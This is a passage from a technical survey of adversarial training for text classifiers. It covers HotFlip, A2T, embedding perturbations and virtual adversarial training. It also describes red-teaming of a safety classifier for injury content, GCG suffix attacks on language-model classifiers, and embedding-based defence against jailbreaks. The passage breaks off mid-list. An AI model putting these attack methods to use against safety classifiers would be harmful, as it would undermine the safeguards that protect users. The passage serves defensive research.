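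Changing only the random seed therefore raised accuracy on old texts more than Samanta and Mehta's retraining did. The networks and attacks were different, so this does not show that the retraining had no effect, but only a new attack on the retrained network could show whether it helped.

Adding a fixed set of crafted texts to the training data can protect a classifier against fresh attacks, but the amount of protection varies widely between datasets. Si and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose only from 1.64% to 3.07%. For RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, accuracy under attack on AG News rose from 25.53% to 44.61%.

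*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, though with small numerical perturbations instead of word changes. One logistic regression model trained on clean data plus ten perturbed copies made against a frozen model. Another trained on perturbations recomputed against its own current weights. New attacks at the larger of two perturbation sizes succeeded 32.20% of the time against the first model and 1.59% against the second.

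Ivgi and Berant compared offline and online crafting on two film review datasets and a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Online crafting made the models substantially more robust than offline crafting on all three. They also tried adding four to eight variants of each training text, made by replacing random words with synonyms without consulting any model. This matched or beat offline crafting and took about a tenth of the training time. That may be because offline crafting tailors its texts to the weaknesses of a classifier that is then discarded.

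Hauser and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that, on Yelp business reviews, a low-compute augmentation that only approximates an attack's output improved robustness more than adversarial training did. Crafted texts may differ too little from the originals to teach a classifier much. On Yelp, 26% of them differed by only one or two words, as one would expect from attacks that stop as soon as the prediction changes.

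### HotFlip inside the training loop

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to craft new texts for every batch. The full attack was too slow for this, so they dropped insertions and deletions, which take much longer to score. They also ran only one backward pass per text and applied all the highest-scoring flips at once, changing up to 20% of the characters.

They compared this classifier with three other character-level classifiers on the whole AG News test set. One was trained normally, one on random character changes, and one on small perturbations of the character embeddings, a method adapted from Miyato and colleagues. The attacker used HotFlip with beam search, again restricted to flips.

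| Training | Error rate on clean articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Embedding perturbation | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training did best on both measures. It lowered the error rate on clean articles by only 0.62 percentage points, or about 47 of the 7,600 articles, which is roughly twice the standard error of a single error rate on this test set. The fall in attack success is much too large to be noise. Training on random character changes barely helped against the attack and slightly raised the error rate, so choosing the characters by gradient mattered.

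The comparison with embedding perturbation favours the HotFlip-trained network, because the attacker flipped characters and only that network had been trained on flipped characters. The table supports training on the kind of change an attacker will make, but it does not show how well either network would withstand other attacks, including HotFlip's own insertions and deletions.

Even after HotFlip training, the attack succeeded on more than two-thirds of the articles. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the attacks used in training and in the test. The training attack makes many flips, all scored on the unaltered text. After the first flip, the other scores are out of date, and some of the flips may work against each other. The test attack uses beam search, which rescores the flips after each change, so it can find combinations that the training attack misses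 and needs only a few flips.

### A2T and crafting before every epoch

Word-level attacks are harder to fit into training because they often use a second neural network to check that the meaning has survived. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a cheaper attack for the purpose, which they called A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". It begins by scoring the importance of each word $x_i$ from the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding $e_i$:

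$$I(x_i) = \left\| \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \right\|_1$$

A word's score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces. Ranking words this way is much faster than TextFooler's method, which reruns the classifier once for every word.

A2T then works down the ranking and tries to replace each word with one of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted so that close neighbours are more likely to be synonyms. These neighbours do not depend on the classifier, so A2T computes them once and stores them. A replacement must be the same part of speech, and the new text must be similar enough to the old one, as measured by DistilBERT, a small transformer. DistilBERT needs about a tenth of the memory of the sentence encoder in TextFooler. Together, these changes cut the attack's running time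 to about a third of TextFooler's.

Yoo and Qi's training schedule lies between offline and online crafting. They trained for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on ordinary texts, then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, they shuffled the data and attacked the current model until they had successful examples equal to 20% of the training set, skipping any text on which the attack failed. They then trained on all the original texts plus the new ones, giving the two losses equal weight. Crafting more texts did not reliably help. On IMDB, 20% gave a more robust model than the larger shares they tried.

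The table shows their results for BERT. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for A2T training. The results are for new attacks on 1,000 test texts. In SNLI, the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. PSO is a word-substitution attack that takes its candidate words from a different dictionary.

| Measure | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
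|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T attack success | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler attack success | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PSO attack success | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.97% → 94.49% | 85.40% → 85.61% | 96.34% → 96.68% | 90.29% → 90.16% |

A2T training worked well against A2T itself but much less well against TextFooler. This is probably because Yoo and Qi strictly limited A2T's substitutions to keep the texts natural, and TextFooler can use substitutions that those limits rule out.

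Yoo and Qi's experiments also show that testing a model on texts crafted against an earlier one can overestimate its robustness. They collected 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT model. The A2T-trained model classified 93.96% of them correctly, but a new TextFooler attack on that model succeeded 66.0% of the time.

Clean accuracy barely changed. The half-point gain on IMDB is probably real, since it is averaged over three runs on 25,000 test reviews. The 0.21-point change on Rotten Tomatoes amounts to about two snippets.

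A variant called A2T-MLM used BERT to propose the replacement words, and it lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, for instance from 85.40% to 83.80% on Rotten Tomatoes. Yoo and Qi suggest that BERT often proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, in which case the model trains on wrong labels. Replacements from synonym lists can also change the meaning. Ivgi and Berant tightened their rules after finding that TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review.

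*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, by Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), crafted word substitutions for BERT in every training batch. The attack picks the word with the largest gradient, generates substitutes with a pretrained BERT, and discards those too far from the original in a synonym-adjusted embedding. It then chooses the substitute that moves the model's summary vector furthest in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. It processes a whole batch in parallel, which makes it fast enough for training.

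On AG News, this reduced TextFooler's success rate from 87.6% to 25.1%, and clean accuracy went from 94.2% to 94.4%. On IMDB, the success rate fell only from 99.0% to 75.3%. IMDB reviews are several times as long as news articles, so an attacker has far more combinations to try. The 75.3% is higher than the 66.0% for A2T, but the two teams ran TextFooler with different limits and on different samples, so the difference does not show that crafting in every batch is worse.

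### People rewriting texts with the help of saliency

Human attackers can avoid the problem of wrong labels by checking what the altered text means. For this reason, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on people in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. The team, at Redwood Research, wanted a language model to continue short stories without introducing an injury to any character. A classifier took three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and rejected the fourth if it seemed to introduce an injury. The team wanted to eliminate cases where the classifier accepted a sentence that did introduce one.

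The team began with 166,210 labelled snippets and then ran three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote stories that described an injury but received a low injury score from the classifier. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that still scored low. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that used gradients to highlight the most salient tokens. Clicking on a token brought up plausible replacements from another language model, sorted by how far each would lower the injury score. This resembles HotFlip, except that a person made the final choice and other people labelled the result.

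After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. For each crafted snippet they added, they removed an ordinary one, so that any improvement could not come from a larger training set. They then measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure, with the tool | Minutes per failure, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 | 20 |
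| After all three rounds | 26 | 44 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool, but they still found failures in under an hour. The remaining failures seemed milder. In a small blind sample, the first classifier's worst failure implied that a character had lost a hand, while the last classifier's worst failure only hinted that someone's father had died. But the researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves, so the contractors' results underestimate what a skilled attacker could do.

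Crafted texts that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining weaknesses had existed before retraining. A developer who sees this pattern has some reason to keep retraining, since each round removes old faults without adding many new ones.

Each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in 100,033 ordinary snippets. Adversarial training therefore did no visible harm, but there were too few misses for the test to detect a modest improvement. The team had also trained the classifiers with a form of virtual adversarial training, but people still fooled the first classifier in 20 minutes.

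### Model size and repeated rounds

Ziegler and colleagues' classifier had 304 million parameters. Later models are far larger, and size alone might make them more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on classifiers fine-tuned from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The six tasks included detecting spam, judging the sentiment of IMDB reviews and comparing the lengths of two words.

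The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. At each step it uses gradients to shortlist replacements for these tokens, computes the exact loss for a sample of the shortlist, and keeps the best replacement. The added tokens are usually gibberish, such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick". A reader would notice them, but they leave the original text intact and seldom change its correct label.

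Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of about 124 million. On word lengths, size made no clear difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on IMDB but not on spam.

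Adversarial training was much more dependable. In each round, Howe and colleagues crafted 200 texts against the current model and added them to a pool. They trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the ordinary data, favouring crafted texts that were recent or had a high loss. They also strengthened the attack each round, because a fixed attack soon stopped finding failures. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved.

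Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer crafted texts, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. Where a larger model started out more robust, it stayed more robust during adversarial training, but the gap did not widen.

Model size mattered more when the test attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, then tested them with tokens inserted nine-tenths of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Robustness from training against GCG carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds tokens at the end.

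Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attack and defence need. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack. This extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested and assumes that the attacker puts the tokens where the defender expects them. When they tested tokens in a different position, each doubling helped the defender even less.

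## Adversarial perturbations of word embeddings

Crafting adversarial texts during training is slow, and some edits change the text's meaning. Miyato and colleagues perturbed the word embeddings instead of the words. This requires no search through possible edits, because a single gradient gives the whole perturbation.

### One step against the gradient

Take a text of $T$ words whose embeddings have $D$ numbers each. Miyato and colleagues join the embeddings end to end into one long vector $s$ with $TD$ components. For an average IMDB review of 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, that makes about 61,000 components. They then want the perturbation $r$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that makes the correct label $y$ least probable. Nobody can find it exactly for a deep network, so they use the same linear approximation as the fast gradient sign method:

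$$r = -\epsilon \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$$

The gradient $g$ points in the direction that raises the correct label's log-probability fastest, so the minus sign makes the perturbation point the opposite way. Dividing $g$ by its length keeps only its direction, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the perturbation.

Here the limit applies to the length of the whole vector (the square root of the sum of its squared components), whereas the fast gradient sign method limits each component separately. The best perturbation of a given length points in the direction of the gradient, so a word that strongly affects the prediction moves further than one that hardly affects it.

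The adversarial loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the shifted point, averaged over the $N$ labelled texts:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_n; \theta)$$

Miyato and colleagues add this to the loss on the unaltered texts and minimise the sum. One training step goes as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of each text in the batch and join them into $s$.
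2. Run the classifier on $s$ and backpropagate. The same backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient $g$ for the embeddings.
3. Compute $r$ from $g$.
4. Run the classifier on $s + r$ with the original label and backpropagate again.
5. Add the two weight gradients and update the weights.

This takes two forward and two backward passes where ordinary training takes one of each, so it roughly doubles the computation. For very long reviews, Miyato and colleagues saved some computation by perturbing only the 400 words at each end.

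The hat on $\hat\theta$ means that backpropagation treats $r$ as a constant. The second backward pass could instead continue through the formula for $r$ and account for how the perturbation changes with the weights, but that would require second derivatives. If $r$ were the worst perturbation within the bound, ignoring this effect would not change the gradient, because the loss is at its maximum there and a slight allowed change in $r$ does not alter it to first order. With a one-step approximation, the gradient might be inaccurate. However, when Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with perturbations that the gradient could pass through, they found that this regularised less well. They suspected that those perturbations were easier for the network to resist.

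### A worked example

Suppose a text has two words with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $s = (1, 0, 0, 1)$. A logistic classifier with weights $w = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)$ gives the text a score, or logit, of $w \cdot s = 1.4$. The probability of label 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-1.4}) = 0.80$. Suppose also that label 1 is correct and $\epsilon = 1$.

For this classifier, $g$ is $(1 - p)\,w$, or about (0.12, 0, 0, 0.16). Dividing $g$ by its length, 0.20, gives (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). The perturbation is therefore $r = (-0.6, 0, 0, -0.8)$, and the shifted text is $s + r = (0.4, 0, 0, 0.2)$.

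| | Logit | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Because the logit is a linear function of the input, this is the worst possible shift of length 1. It lowers the logit by $\epsilon$ times the length of $w$ for any text.

The classifier can reduce this damage by relying on its words more evenly. On the original text, the gradient raises both non-zero weights at the same rate, 0.20. On the perturbed text, it raises the first, smaller weight at 0.16 and the second at 0.08, so the gap between them starts to narrow.

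Goodfellow and colleagues analysed the same case for the fast gradient sign method and compared it with weight decay, which penalises large weights directly. Weight decay applies however well the classifier performs, while the adversarial penalty fades once the classifier is confident. If the logit in the example were 10 instead of 1.4, the same perturbation would raise the loss by less than 0.0001.

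### Why the embeddings must be normalised

The pixels of an image have fixed values, but training adjusts a model's embeddings along with its other weights, so it can make the perturbation harmless by enlarging the embeddings. If the embeddings in the example are multiplied by 10 and the weights are divided by 10, the logit is still 1.4, and the classifier's predictions on ordinary texts don't change. But a shift of length 1 now lowers the logit by only 0.1 and raises the loss only from 0.22 to 0.24, although the classifier has learned nothing about the words. Goodfellow and colleagues had encountered this problem when they perturbed the hidden layers of image networks, whose units grew very large as a result.

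Miyato and colleagues blocked this route by normalising the embedding table. For each word $k$ in a vocabulary of $K$ words, they replaced the embedding $v_k$ with

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j \left(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\right)^2$$

where $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts and the operations apply to each component separately. Over the running text, every component then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If training multiplies the whole table by 10, the division cancels it.

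Weighting by frequency probably matters because most words in a vocabulary are rare. An unweighted average would depend mainly on those words, so training could enlarge the embeddings of common words while barely changing the average.

Normalisation also sets a scale for $\epsilon$. An embedding of 256 numbers, each with variance 1, has a typical length of 16, and the vector $s$ for an average IMDB review has a length of about 247. An $\epsilon$ of 5, which worked well on IMDB, is 2% of that length. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the review, moves each word's embedding by about 0.3.

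Miyato and colleagues used the same $\epsilon$ for every text in a dataset, so the words of a long review move less than those of a short one. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, made $\epsilon$ proportional to the square root of the number of components in $s$, which keeps the relative size of the shift constant. They set $\epsilon$ to 1% of the typical length of $s$ for two of their datasets and 5% for the rest. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) applies the same gradient step to a transformer's token embeddings with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, but without a known scale, that value does not show that its perturbations are effectively 500 times smaller than Miyato and colleagues'.

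Even with the overall scale fixed, training can rearrange the embeddings. In Miyato and colleagues' IMDB model, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" before adversarial training, because the two occur in similar contexts. Afterwards it was the 19th-nearest, and the cosine distance between the two had grown from 0.361 to 0.463. "Good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Miyato and colleagues attribute the change to adversarial training penalising a model in which a small shift can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They looked at only a few words, but the change is in the expected direction.

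Later work on transformers did not always keep the normalisation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbed the embeddings of pretrained models without it. That is probably less risky in fine-tuning, which leaves the embeddings little time to grow. *DeBERTa* (2020) brought normalisation back for a different reason. Embedding lengths vary between words and between models, and they vary more in models with billions of parameters, which made adversarial training unstable. *DeBERTa* therefore normalised each word's embedding before perturbing it, and found that this helped larger models more. It applied the method only to its 1.5-billion-parameter model, on one set of benchmark tasks.

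### Where dropout enters

Miyato and colleagues also used dropout, a regulariser that sets a random share of a network's values to zero at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. In their released code, TensorFlow's *research/adversarial_text/layers.py* (2017), the embedding layer normalises the embedding table, looks up the words, then applies dropout. For each text, it draws one random pattern of zeros and applies it to every word's embedding. According to a comment in the code, this slightly improves performance.

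Miyato and colleagues add the perturbation $r$ after dropout and report that this order worked best. A plausible reason is that dropout would otherwise have deleted a random part of $r$, leaving a weaker perturbation that no longer pointed along the gradient.

Zhu and colleagues describe a related problem with dropout deeper in the network. Each new dropout mask in effect creates a new network, so a perturbation computed under one mask is not the worst case under the next. They therefore use the same mask for all the passes on a batch.

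Miyato and colleagues tuned the dropout rate and $\epsilon$ on held-out data for each method. The baseline without perturbations also had a tuned dropout rate, so $\epsilon$ was the only extra setting.

### A regulariser, not a defence

Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a way to regularise a classifier. They said it was not a defence because the perturbed embeddings do not match any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

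The numbers from IMDB support the first reason. If "good" and "bad" both have the typical length of 16, a cosine distance of 0.361 puts them 13.6 apart. A perturbation of length $\epsilon = 5$ applied entirely to "good" would move it less than halfway to "bad", and in practice the perturbation is spread over all the words of the review. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to the most similar token in the vocabulary and recovered the original tokens, even though the embeddings had changed substantially.

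Zhu and colleagues take a more favourable view of what such training covers, calling an embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text because it can make changes that no edit can produce. This is true only if the norm bound is large enough to include the edits. A swap from "good" to "bad" lies well outside the bound that Miyato and colleagues used. Typos can be even further away, since a misspelling may split a word into entirely different tokens. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) applies one-step embedding perturbations to fine-tuning methods that train only a small part of a model, but handles character edits separately, by generating the edited texts and using gradients to pick the worst.

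Some researchers now use embedding perturbations for defence. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) discusses using them against jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to bypass its safety training. Searching for a perturbation among embeddings is much faster than searching for a harmful prompt among tokens. The paper gives a theoretical reason why training with these perturbations can help against real prompts: a robustness bound that improves as the perturbations grow. But the proof concerns simplified linear transformers, and the effect depends on the size of the perturbation, so it doesn't show that the small shifts in Miyato and colleagues' classifier would stop an attacker.

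### Perturbations that point towards real words

Since the perturbed embeddings match no word, a developer cannot read them to find out what the classifier is sensitive to. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, addressed this by allowing only shifts built from directions towards other words. For the $t$-th word of a text, with embedding $w^{(t)}$, the direction towards word $k$ of the vocabulary is

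$$d_k^{(t)} = \frac{w_k - w^{(t)}}{\|w_k - w^{(t)}\|_2}$$

Each direction has length 1, however far away the other word is. The perturbation of the $t$-th word is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$r^{(t)} = \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)} d_k^{(t)}$$

The attack then chooses the weights $\alpha$ instead of choosing $r$ freely. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights in the text, evaluated at zero weights, and sets the weights to this gradient scaled to length $\epsilon$. By the chain rule, each component of the unscaled gradient is the dot product of $d_k^{(t)}$ with the loss gradient at the word's embedding. This equals HotFlip's estimate of the change in loss from replacing the word with word $k$, divided by the distance between the two words' embeddings.

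Calculating directions between all pairs of words would take too much computation, since a vocabulary of 87,000 words has more than seven billion ordered pairs. Sato and colleagues used only the ten words nearest to each word in the text, reasoning that distant words are mostly unrelated. They recomputed these neighbours at every training iteration because the embeddings kept changing.

The small embeddings from earlier illustrate how the weights work. "Good" is at (1.0, 0.2), and its neighbours are "decent" at (0.8, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.9, −0.3). Suppose the correct label is positive and the loss falls equally fast as either component of "good" increases. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the weight for "bad" is 0.097 and the weight for "decent" is −0.023. The word moves to (0.994, 0.085), mostly towards "bad" and slightly away from "decent". The shift has a length of 0.115, which is more than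 $\epsilon$ because $\epsilon$ limits the weights, not the shift. For the same reason, although Sato and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 15 for their method and 5 for the original, the shifts are not necessarily three times as long.

#### Reading the perturbations as text

Sato and colleagues interpreted each perturbation by taking the neighbour with the largest weight at each position. In a positive review, the strongest shift moved "better" towards "worse". In a model that finds grammatical errors, the method moved the wrongly used word "practise" towards the correct word, "play". When they interpreted the original method's perturbations by picking the word in the most similar direction, the results made no sense. For example, "practise" moved towards the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY".

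Sato and colleagues could also turn a perturbation into a crafted text by carrying out its strongest word replacement in full. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the classifier's prediction for a scathing review from negative to positive. A reader would see no difference in sentiment, so the new prediction is a mistake. They presented such texts as typical examples and gave no success rate.

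Replacing "better" with "worse" is different because it may reverse the correct label, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. The grammar example has the same problem, since "play" is no longer an error. In both cases, training still uses the old label.

This is less harmful than training on a crafted text with the wrong label, because the embedding of "better" moves only part of the way towards "worse". The classifier still has to classify the review as positive, and it can do that by keeping the two words well apart, as happened with "good" and "bad". If the shift reached "worse", the classifier would learn to treat the two words as having the same meaning.

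Restricted perturbations matched or outperformed free ones on most datasets, although Sato and colleagues had expected the restriction to raise the error rate. Moving each word only along its single best direction did worse on IMDB.

### Moving fewer words, each towards one neighbour

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, object to this method for two reasons. The weights can be negative, so a word may move away from its neighbours, which is hard to interpret as replacing it with another word. The method also still shifts every word in the text, which makes the result less like real text and may increase the chance of reversing the label.

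Their alternative, sparsified projected gradient descent, starts from the free perturbation of Miyato and colleagues. For each word, it finds the neighbour whose direction is closest to that of the shift and keeps only the part of the shift that points towards that neighbour. In the example with "good", the free shift of length 0.1 points most nearly towards "bad". Projecting it onto that direction leaves a shift of length 0.083, to which "decent" no longer contributes. The method then sets the smallest shifts in the text to zero. At the 75% sparsity that Barham and Feizi chose, it shifts about 60 words of a 240-word review.

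Anyone reproducing the method should check two details. The prose description sets only the smallest quarter of the shifts to zero, but the printed algorithm keeps only the largest quarter. The algorithm's version fits the stated aim of changing few words. The algorithm also scales every word's shift to the same length before ranking the shifts by length, so they would all tie. Presumably the scaling should use the gradient of the whole text, as in the original method.

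Barham and Feizi trained IMDB classifiers with all three methods and used a language model trained on IMDB to measure how natural the perturbed reviews were. The model's perplexity is lower for more probable sequences of words. Unaltered reviews had a perplexity of 117.93.

| Method | Allowed shifts | Words moved | $\epsilon$ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | any direction | all | 5 | 122.53 |
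| Sato and colleagues | combinations of directions to 15 neighbours | all | 15 | 123.86 |
| Barham and Feizi | towards one of 15 neighbours | about a quarter | 25 | 119.02 |

The sparse method raised perplexity by 1.09, compared with 4.60 for the original method. The increase was a little under a quarter as large, but this may be because the sparse method shifted only about a quarter of the words, so it does not show that each individual shift was more natural. The large $\epsilon$ of 25 is probably necessary because, with 256 components, the gradient seldom points close to any neighbour, and the projection removes much of the shift.

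Barham and Feizi concluded that more realistic perturbations regularise better. Their results give this little support, since the three classifiers had almost identical error rates. The results do show that a classifier can get nearly the same benefit when most of the word embeddings in a text are left unperturbed.

From the perturbed reviews they inspected, Barham and Feizi judged that clear reversals of the label were rare. But nothing in the method forbids a shift from "better" towards "worse", and they admit that it protects the label only indirectly. They suggest adding a language model $p_l(x \mid y)$ that estimates how probable a text is among texts of class $y$, and computing the perturbation from

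$$g = \nabla_x \left[ \log p(y \mid x) - \log p_l(x \mid y) \right]$$

Moving against this gradient lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label while keeping the text typical of that label. They left this for future work.

Other researchers changed the set of neighbours instead. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) replaces a word's embedding with a weighted average of its synonyms' embeddings. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the result lies in the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The attack searches for the worst weights, with a penalty that favours concentrating the weight on one synonym, because a mixture of several usually matches no real word. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) samples points from a similar region, widened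 to include synonyms of synonyms.

This region includes the synonyms themselves, which a small shift from the original word does not reach, so it contains the replacements an attacker might make. It also excludes "worse" as a replacement for "better" if the synonym list is sound.

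## Virtual adversarial training on unlabelled text

Ordinary adversarial training uses the correct label twice, first to find the harmful perturbation and then to compute the loss. It therefore cannot use the 50,000 unlabelled reviews in IMDB. Virtual adversarial training replaces the label with the classifier's own prediction, so it works on text with or without labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and tested it on images and synthetic data. A year later, Miyato and colleagues applied it to normalised word embeddings.

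### The prediction in place of the label

Suppose a classifier gives an unlabelled review an 80% chance of being positive. Nobody has checked whether the review is positive, but a small shift in its embeddings should not change the 80% by much. The method measures the change with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the classes:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

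The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. As before, $s$ stands for the joined word embeddings of a text and $\hat\theta$ for the current weights. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the shift within the norm bound that changes the prediction most:

$$r = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s + r; \hat\theta)\right]$$

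The virtual adversarial loss is the divergence at that shift, averaged over all $N'$ texts, with or without labels:

$$L_{\text{v-adv}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N'} \sum_{n=1}^{N'} \mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot \mid s_n; \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s_n + r_n; \theta)\right]$$

Training minimises $L(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{v-adv}}(\theta)$, where $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the labelled texts and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

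If a prediction put all its probability on one class, the KL divergence would reduce to $-\log$ of that class's probability at $s + r$. This is the ordinary adversarial loss with the predicted class in place of the true label, which is why the method is called "virtual". In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a more general account of the method, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) argue that the prediction is a reasonable substitute because it should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. But people mostly use semi-supervised learning when they have few labels, which is when the prediction is least reliable.

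As in the labelled method, backpropagation treats the perturbation as a constant, but here it also holds the prediction for the unperturbed text constant. Miyato and colleagues got better results this way in the 2015 experiments. If the prediction for the unperturbed text were not held constant, training could also lower the loss by shifting it towards the prediction for the perturbed text.

### Finding a direction when the gradient is zero

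The labelled method finds its perturbation from the gradient of the loss at the unperturbed text. That fails here because the two predictions are identical at $r = 0$, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient is therefore also zero and gives no direction for the perturbation.

The first term of the expansion that matters is therefore the second-order one:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s + r)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

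Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the components of $r$, taken at $r = 0$. Multiplying an eigenvector of $H$ by $H$ scales it without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. Among shifts of length $\epsilon$, $r^\top H r$ is largest along the unit eigenvector $u$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, so the worst perturbation is approximately $\epsilon u$, and the loss there is about $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$.

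Computing $H$ is infeasible because it would have 3.7 billion entries for an average IMDB review, which has about 61,000 embedding components. Power iteration finds $u$ without constructing $H$. It starts from a random unit vector $d$, a mixture of all the eigenvectors, and repeatedly replaces $d$ with $Hd$, scaled back to length 1. Each multiplication increases the share of $u$ in the mixture because $u$ has the largest eigenvalue. The process converges to $u$ unless the initial $d$ is exactly perpendicular to it.

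The product $Hd$ also needs no Hessian. It is the rate at which the gradient changes along $d$, so comparing the gradients at two nearby points estimates it:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r \mathrm{KL}\,\big|_{r = \xi d} - \nabla_r \mathrm{KL}\,\big|_{r = 0}}{\xi}$$

where $\xi$ is a small number. The second gradient is zero, and scaling the result to a fixed length removes the division by $\xi$. A single gradient $g$, taken at $s + \xi d$ instead of at $s$, therefore gives one full step of power iteration, and the perturbation is

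$$r = \epsilon \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

One step is usually enough. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Miyato and colleagues got error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four steps. They warned that other models and datasets might need more steps, because the first step is accurate only if $\lambda_1$ is much larger than the other eigenvalues.

This condition always holds for sentiment classifiers with two classes. Their predictions depend only on the difference between the two class scores, so $H$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector is the gradient of that difference, and the labelled method moves the text along the same line. With two classes, the label therefore determines only the sign of the perturbation. For a classifier of the 55 topics in RCV1, $H$ can have up to 54 non-zero eigenvalues, so one step might be less accurate.

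### What a training step costs

For each unlabelled text, a training step goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on $s$ and store its prediction.
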